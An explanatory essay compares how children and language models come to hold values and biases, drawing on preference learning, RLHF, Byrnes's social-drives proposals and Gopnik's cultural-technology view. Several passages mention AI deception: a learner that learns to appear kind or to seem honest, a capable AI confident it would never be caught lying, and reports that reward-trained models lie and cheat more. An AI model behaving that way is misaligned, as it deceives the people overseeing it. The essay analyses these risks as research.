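People may also still be finding out what they like or how a game works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's choices approach the best ones over time, it can find the best action but not how much better that action is. For example, someone who ends up always choosing group A might value it slightly more or vastly more. If the person instead follows the softmax rule with increasingly accurate estimates, the observer can recover the values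 from how often the person chooses each option. The randomness in these choices helps because the person chooses an option more often the more strongly they prefer it.

All of these approaches make assumptions, but some are less demanding than others. Skalse and Abate show that a program using the softmax rule can still identify the best behaviour when people depart from the rule, as long as they take the best action more often than any other. It can rank all the other behaviours correctly only if people follow the rule, though it may have their sensitivity wrong. The weaker condition seems reasonable for a shopper choosing between familiar brands, but more doubtful for a new player with 60 seconds on the clock.

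### How this differs from training a language model

Pretraining and fine-tuning on example responses, including distillation, both train a language model to match text. Neither requires it to infer rewards or explain why someone wrote the text. The model may still come to represent writers' aims if doing so helps it predict their words.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is much closer to inverse reinforcement learning, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the two as similar in spirit. A reward model usually learns from comparisons through the same softmax rule, so if raters prefer one response to another 70% of the time, it learns to score that response about 0.85 higher. The same ambiguity arises, because the score would be the same whether raters chose an answer because it is true, because it flatters them or because they did not read the other one carefully.

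But the evidence differs. A rater compares responses because a developer asked them to, whereas a player who gives away an onion is pursuing a goal in the game and loses a little by doing so. The reward model also works from the text itself, while the kitchen agents worked from 18 numbers that the researchers chose because they seemed useful.

Oliveira and colleagues point out that training an agent to copy each group would also have reproduced its average behaviour, but they see two advantages in learning a reward function. It can guide behaviour in new situations, such as a kitchen where the steps that players took would no longer lead to the bridge, and people can inspect it. If an agent learned from a manager who prefers to hire from group A, a developer could find the preference in the weight on group membership and set that weight to zero. In a language model, the same preference would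 be spread across billions of parameters.

Inspection works only if the features include what the choices depend on. If the list leaves out group membership but includes an applicant's neighbourhood, the manager's bias may appear as a preference for certain neighbourhoods, which a developer could easily mistake for concern about commutes.

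## Arguments about how far children and models are alike

The agents in the onion kitchen game had only the goals that a program had inferred from the players, whereas a child who watches adults already wants food, comfort and company. Researchers disagree about how much such differences matter, and so about how much human development can reveal about the values of AI systems.

### People as the one working example

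People are the only learners known to acquire human values. In 2022, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, argued that their colleagues should start from this example. Many people come to care about their friends, dogs and even diamonds. Something in their brains and experience causes this, so an explanation exists even if nobody has found it. By contrast, an AI design that has never been built may have no version that works.

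On this view, evolution gave people a way of learning rather than writing values directly into the brain, and each person's values grow out of that learning and their own experiences. Developers therefore would not need to repeat human evolution, just as the Wright brothers did not need to evolve a bird to build an aeroplane. If human values turn out to depend on some special feature of the brain, developers would need to know that too.

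Critics reply that people treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power, and that people care much less about animals. Supporters answer that some people care about far weaker creatures, and that researchers could find out how they come to care. But upbringing is only part of what makes adults behave well. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems as they constrain people.

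This is a good reason to study people, but it doesn't show that any particular finding will transfer to models. The explanation of how children come to care about others could depend on something models lack. Human learning also produces prejudice. Whatever leads a child to care about a friend may also have led most of the preschoolers in the 2017 experiments to prefer the woman the actors smiled at.

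Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem starts out rather like an untrained neural network and learns almost anything from experience. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning. If this division is right, experiments that vary what children see test only half of the process, because every child already has a steering subsystem.

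### Whether watching is enough

Byrnes doubts that human experience would produce human values in a learner with different innate drives. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that observation supplies an "is" and never an "ought". In his example, an observer sees a man in a queue and learns that he gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. This tells someone who already likes ice cream how to get some, but it gives nobody a new desire.

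Most people get more than information from watching others, and Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Another, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that Approval Reward also responds to imagined approval, so people take pride in following a norm even when alone.

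On this account, people imitate others because they want to, and they choose whom to imitate. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. A learner without social drives could have the same childhood and learn the same facts about kindness, but would use those facts only to get what it already wanted. It might learn to appear kind when that was useful.

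*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that the variety among children doesn't tell us how an AI would turn out after attending the same kindergarten. Some children learn to be cruel and others to be kind, but the human brain is predisposed towards both.

Language models acquire human-like behaviour in a way that people cannot. When a person hears a word, the brain predicts a sound, but saying the word requires commands to the mouth, and the brain has no simple way to convert one into the other. In pretraining, when the next letter in the text is "a", the training makes the model more likely to produce "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. It requires no wish to imitate and has no counterpart to the teenager's contempt for a skateboarder.

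Several findings about children fit this account. The Kraków children recognised the red player's coldness but did not share it. They liked him less for it, so they probably had little wish to be like him. The children who protested when a puppet left out a useless step seem to have learned a norm as well as a fact. Toddlers who avoided an action only while a disapproving adult could see them were responding to the adult's reaction, but they showed no sign of the private pride that Byrnes describes in older people.

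The motives that Byrnes proposes make it harder to explain why adults acquired a bias from what they believed were a computer's random choices, because people have nothing to gain from a computer's approval. Unless these adults treated the computer as a person, seeing something chosen may make people like it slightly more without any of those motives.

### Giving a machine social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers building such drives into a hypothetical future AI that learns as the brain does, mainly from rewards. Its programmers would have to write the reward function, and he proposes Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward as a starting point. He does not expect copying these drives directly to work, because in people they have always come with a human body, culture and pace of life.

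The system would also need some way to tell whose feelings count. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for things like faces, voices and ways of walking, and that experience extends their sympathy to some other creatures but not all. An AI could be indifferent to people if its detectors missed them, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if the detectors were too broad.

People's social drives also have hostile versions, which Byrnes would mostly leave out of an AI. One makes it pleasant to see an enemy suffer, and another makes people want to pick fights with enemies. If he is right, a parent's coldness towards a stranger could keep the child from sympathising with the stranger, or it could lead the child to see the stranger as an enemy and welcome their misfortunes. The preschool experiments cannot distinguish these effects, since most of them asked only which person the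 child preferred.

Byrnes also describes two ways to acquire a value that one is proud of. A man may become a proud wine expert because friends he admires love wine. Or he may love wine first, then come to admire other people who love it and take pride in being like them. A preschooler who copies an admired parent's coldness takes the first route. Byrnes is wary of that route for AI because a system that seeks someone's approval could easily learn to seem honest without being honest.

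Byrnes is unsure whether good behaviour learned in this way would survive a large difference in power. A person tempted to lie may imagine being caught, but a far more capable AI might know that it never would be. He argues both sides and concludes that pride in one's own honesty can last in this situation, but only if the drives are set up correctly.

No one has tried any of this in an AI, and Byrnes's account of the brain circuits behind the drives is a hypothesis. His argument is therefore more useful for showing what a comparison with children leaves out than for predicting how a particular machine will behave.

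Other researchers are more hopeful about language models. Byrnes debated the lessons of human development in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), where he argued that almost all of Pope and Belrose's case would fail if developers trained future AI differently. In a discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; “ASI” means artificial superintelligence), a reader suggested that a model could pick up human social instincts by imitating people, and keep those instincts as it became more capable.

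Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about models left in a sealed box for thousands of years to develop new science. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that the influence of human text would gradually fade. The reader objected that people do this too without becoming ruthless. The dispute concerns future systems. Byrnes accepts that today's language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, because they learned from what people wrote.

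### Passing on values or having them

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues reject the comparison between a model and a child. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik describe language models as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others already know. Children imitate too, but they also investigate what is true about the world. In one test, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler or a round-bottomed teapot. The ruler is more closely associated with compasses, but the teapot would work. Children chose objects like the teapot more often than the models did.

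*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument by comparing large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want into one number, and a language model condenses a vast body of text in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is, in effect, getting help from thousands of earlier job applicants. People create new beliefs and values, while cultural technologies transmit and organise them. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

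If this is right, a model with stereotyped word associations is like a library with prejudiced books. The prejudice would belong to the writers, and it would make no sense to ask whether the model has adopted it. The comparison suits base models, which continue a sentence beginning "We are" much as its human author might have.

The comparison with a library suits other findings less well. A student model can come to name owls as its favourite animal after training on lists of numbers, whereas adding such lists to a library would not change what it recommends. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that models made fairly consistent choices between tasks, and that the models' training objectives did not explain many of those choices. These results show that a model can have leanings of its own that are more than a summary of what its sources say, which is enough to make the question of adoption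 worth asking. They do not show that a model cares about anything as a child does.

Farrell and colleagues' comparison of models to bureaucracies is more useful for thinking about harm. They note that bureaucratic categories can contain oppressive assumptions, though categories have no beliefs. Similarly, an applicant who loses a job because of a model's stereotype is no better off if the model reproduced the stereotype without believing it.

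Children and models also learn from different sources. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare ones. A child learns from a few adults, who may be much more or much less prejudiced than their neighbours. A child of unusually fair-minded parents might learn mostly from them, but the same parents' opinions would be a tiny minority in a model's training text.

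AI models can now discover things that nobody knew, contrary to the claim that they only pass on existing knowledge. In 2026, they disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that such results build on a large body of human ideas, and that mathematicians could understand the unit distance result using concepts they already had. The results were still new, but they are mathematical and leave open whether a model can originate a new value.

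### What agents change

Unlike a library, an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can act on what it has learned. In the discussion of his 2026 post, Byrnes gives the example of a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. This only predicts what a person would say, but once the model can use tools, the same prediction can become an action directed at a goal.

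A model might predict that a manager will invite applicants from one group, and an agent built on that model might send the invitations without needing to form a view about which applicants are better. Whether the agent has adopted the manager's bias or is only reproducing it still matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere. If it is copying one manager, a description of a fairer manager should change its choices, whereas a preference of its own should persist.

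Developers also train agents with rewards for completing tasks, which could weaken the influence of human text. Byrnes argues that this influence is still dominant. In a made-up example, suppose that an untrained model has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of completing a difficult task, that learning from human examples raises it to 0.001, and that reinforcement learning raises it to 0.9. The information each stage adds, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the improvement:

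log₂(0.001 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the information, although the second stage turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

A reader of the post objected that some bits matter much more than others. A model needs a great deal of information to know which pastry each bakery is famous for, but a goal or a disposition may need very little. Byrnes thought this was reasonable. The objection is especially relevant to social bias, because a rule such as "when in doubt, choose group A" is very short. Reinforcement learning could therefore add or remove a bias while leaving almost all of a model's knowledge unchanged.

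In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, the interviewer asked what to make of a coding agent that had become surprisingly capable but was still friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the friendliness in human text usually persists when the situation changes, and that models inherit this. He says training that rewards success by any available means then dilutes it, at a rate nobody knows. He cites reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

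An agent that learns from rewards is more like a child in that it too can learn from the results of its own actions. But a child's rewards include a parent's smile, while the agent's may depend only on whether a program passes its tests. Making models more like agents therefore does not necessarily make them learn values more as children do.

### How much language each receives

Models also learn from far more language than children do. Frank (2023) estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. Frank (2025) gave a wider range in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* of at least three to four orders of magnitude and sometimes as many as six.

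If a four-year-old has heard 10 million words, a model trained on 10 billion words has learned from 1,000 times as much language, and one trained on 10 trillion has learned from a million times as much. At the child's rate of 2.5 million words a year, hearing 10 trillion words would take four million years.

Frank proposes three possible reasons why children need so much less data than models. They may start with some concepts, they connect words with what they see and do, and they learn by interacting with other people. Each could also affect how children learn a bias. A child who hears that Flurps are bad may already expect groups of people to differ in important ways, may see disgust on the speaker's face, and can ask what the Flurps did, whereas a model can't ask questions during pretraining.

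### One minute of video and trillions of words

The preschoolers in the 2017 experiments watched about one minute of video in total, while a model's association between women and home may come from millions of sentences. Both results look like learned bias, but they probably need different explanations.

A very large body of text can reveal very small differences in how writers describe groups. Suppose writers describe one group warmly 51% of the time and another 50%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 39,000 descriptions of each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trillions of words of training text could easily contain that many, but a child who heard ten descriptions of each group every day would need almost 11 years to hear them, and would have to remember them all.

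The video contained very few examples, but they were all consistent. A few examples are enough only for a learner who already knows a good deal. The child has to know what a scowl means and to assume that it was prompted by something about the person who receives it. By the age of four, children have seen thousands of smiles and scowls from which to learn this.

Biases learned in these two ways should need different remedies. Balancing the training text should weaken an association that a model learned from averages, while adding one sentence should make almost no difference. A child who drew a conclusion from seeing someone act coldly once might change it after hearing one good reason for the coldness.

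But models can also learn quickly after pretraining. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to change how GPT-4o behaved in unrelated conversations. The fairest comparison for the preschoolers' minute of video is therefore a small fine-tuning set, or a short passage in a prompt, given to a pretrained model. Pretraining is better compared with the years of experience the children already had. Researchers who compare the minute of video with the trillions of words in pretraining leave out those years.

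It is unclear how children acquire most of their prejudice. If they mostly draw conclusions from a few striking events, the video experiments are a good guide. If bias mostly builds up from thousands of slight differences in how people behave, the television recordings are more realistic and a model's pretraining is a closer parallel.

### What comes first

The order of experience may matter as well as the amount. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes evidence that language models resist further training and tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, an effect known as alignment elasticity. It also reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and that part of this reduction remained after later training.

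This resembles the common belief that early childhood shapes people the most. Baron and Banaji found that six-year-olds and adults had similar IAT scores, which is compatible with that belief, but they did not follow the same people as they grew up.

In models, pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, so its lasting influence could be due to its size rather than its timing. A child's first years supply only a small share of the language the child will eventually hear. If size is what matters, pretraining's lasting influence is weak evidence about early childhood. Researchers could separate the effects of size and timing by giving identical models the same documents at the beginning or the end of pretraining and then fine-tuning them in the same way.

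Children also learn in a more predictable order than models do. A child usually meets the family first and the neighbours later, and can judge the neighbours by what the family has taught. Developers usually mix their pretraining text, so a model may read an insult, a history of the group it insults and an apology in any order. The order still has some influence on models. When Tang and colleagues changed only the order of the pretraining data, a teacher model's favourite animal passed to far fewer student models.

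### Which sources a model believes

Children can protect themselves from some bad information by trusting accurate speakers more than inaccurate ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can learn to do something similar.

Researchers invented new names for well-known people and fine-tuned a model on statements linking each name to a person. Every statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Only statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, but with no corresponding questions and answers. In tests, the model made more use of the new statements with the first tag.

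The model had learned how much to learn from each kind of text without being told what the tags meant. This effect is called "implicit meta-learning". Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in a model trained to recognise images of handwritten digits, so it does not depend on language.

The result reduces the contrast between models and preschoolers, who trust selectively. A model still has to predict a careless writer's mistakes, but it can apparently learn to rely on them less when it answers questions. But real text is much messier than the experiment, because a newspaper or an author is not consistently right or wrong, and the signs of reliability are harder to detect than a tag.

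Reliability in this experiment also meant agreement with the rest of the training data, which can be wrong. If most of the text about a group repeats a false stereotype, sources that repeat it will look more reliable than accurate sources that contradict it. A child in a prejudiced town has the same problem, but can sometimes check a claim by meeting the people it is about.

A source's values are harder to check than its facts, because no set of questions and answers can show that it is right to dislike someone. But a source that earns trust on facts could then have more influence on likes and dislikes. To test this in a model, researchers could train it on two sources, one accurate about ordinary facts and one inaccurate, and then have each express dislike of a different invented group. They could then check whether the model had adopted the accurate source's dislike or merely knew about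 both. Preschoolers could take the same test with two speakers, one who names objects correctly and one who makes mistakes such as calling a ball a shoe.
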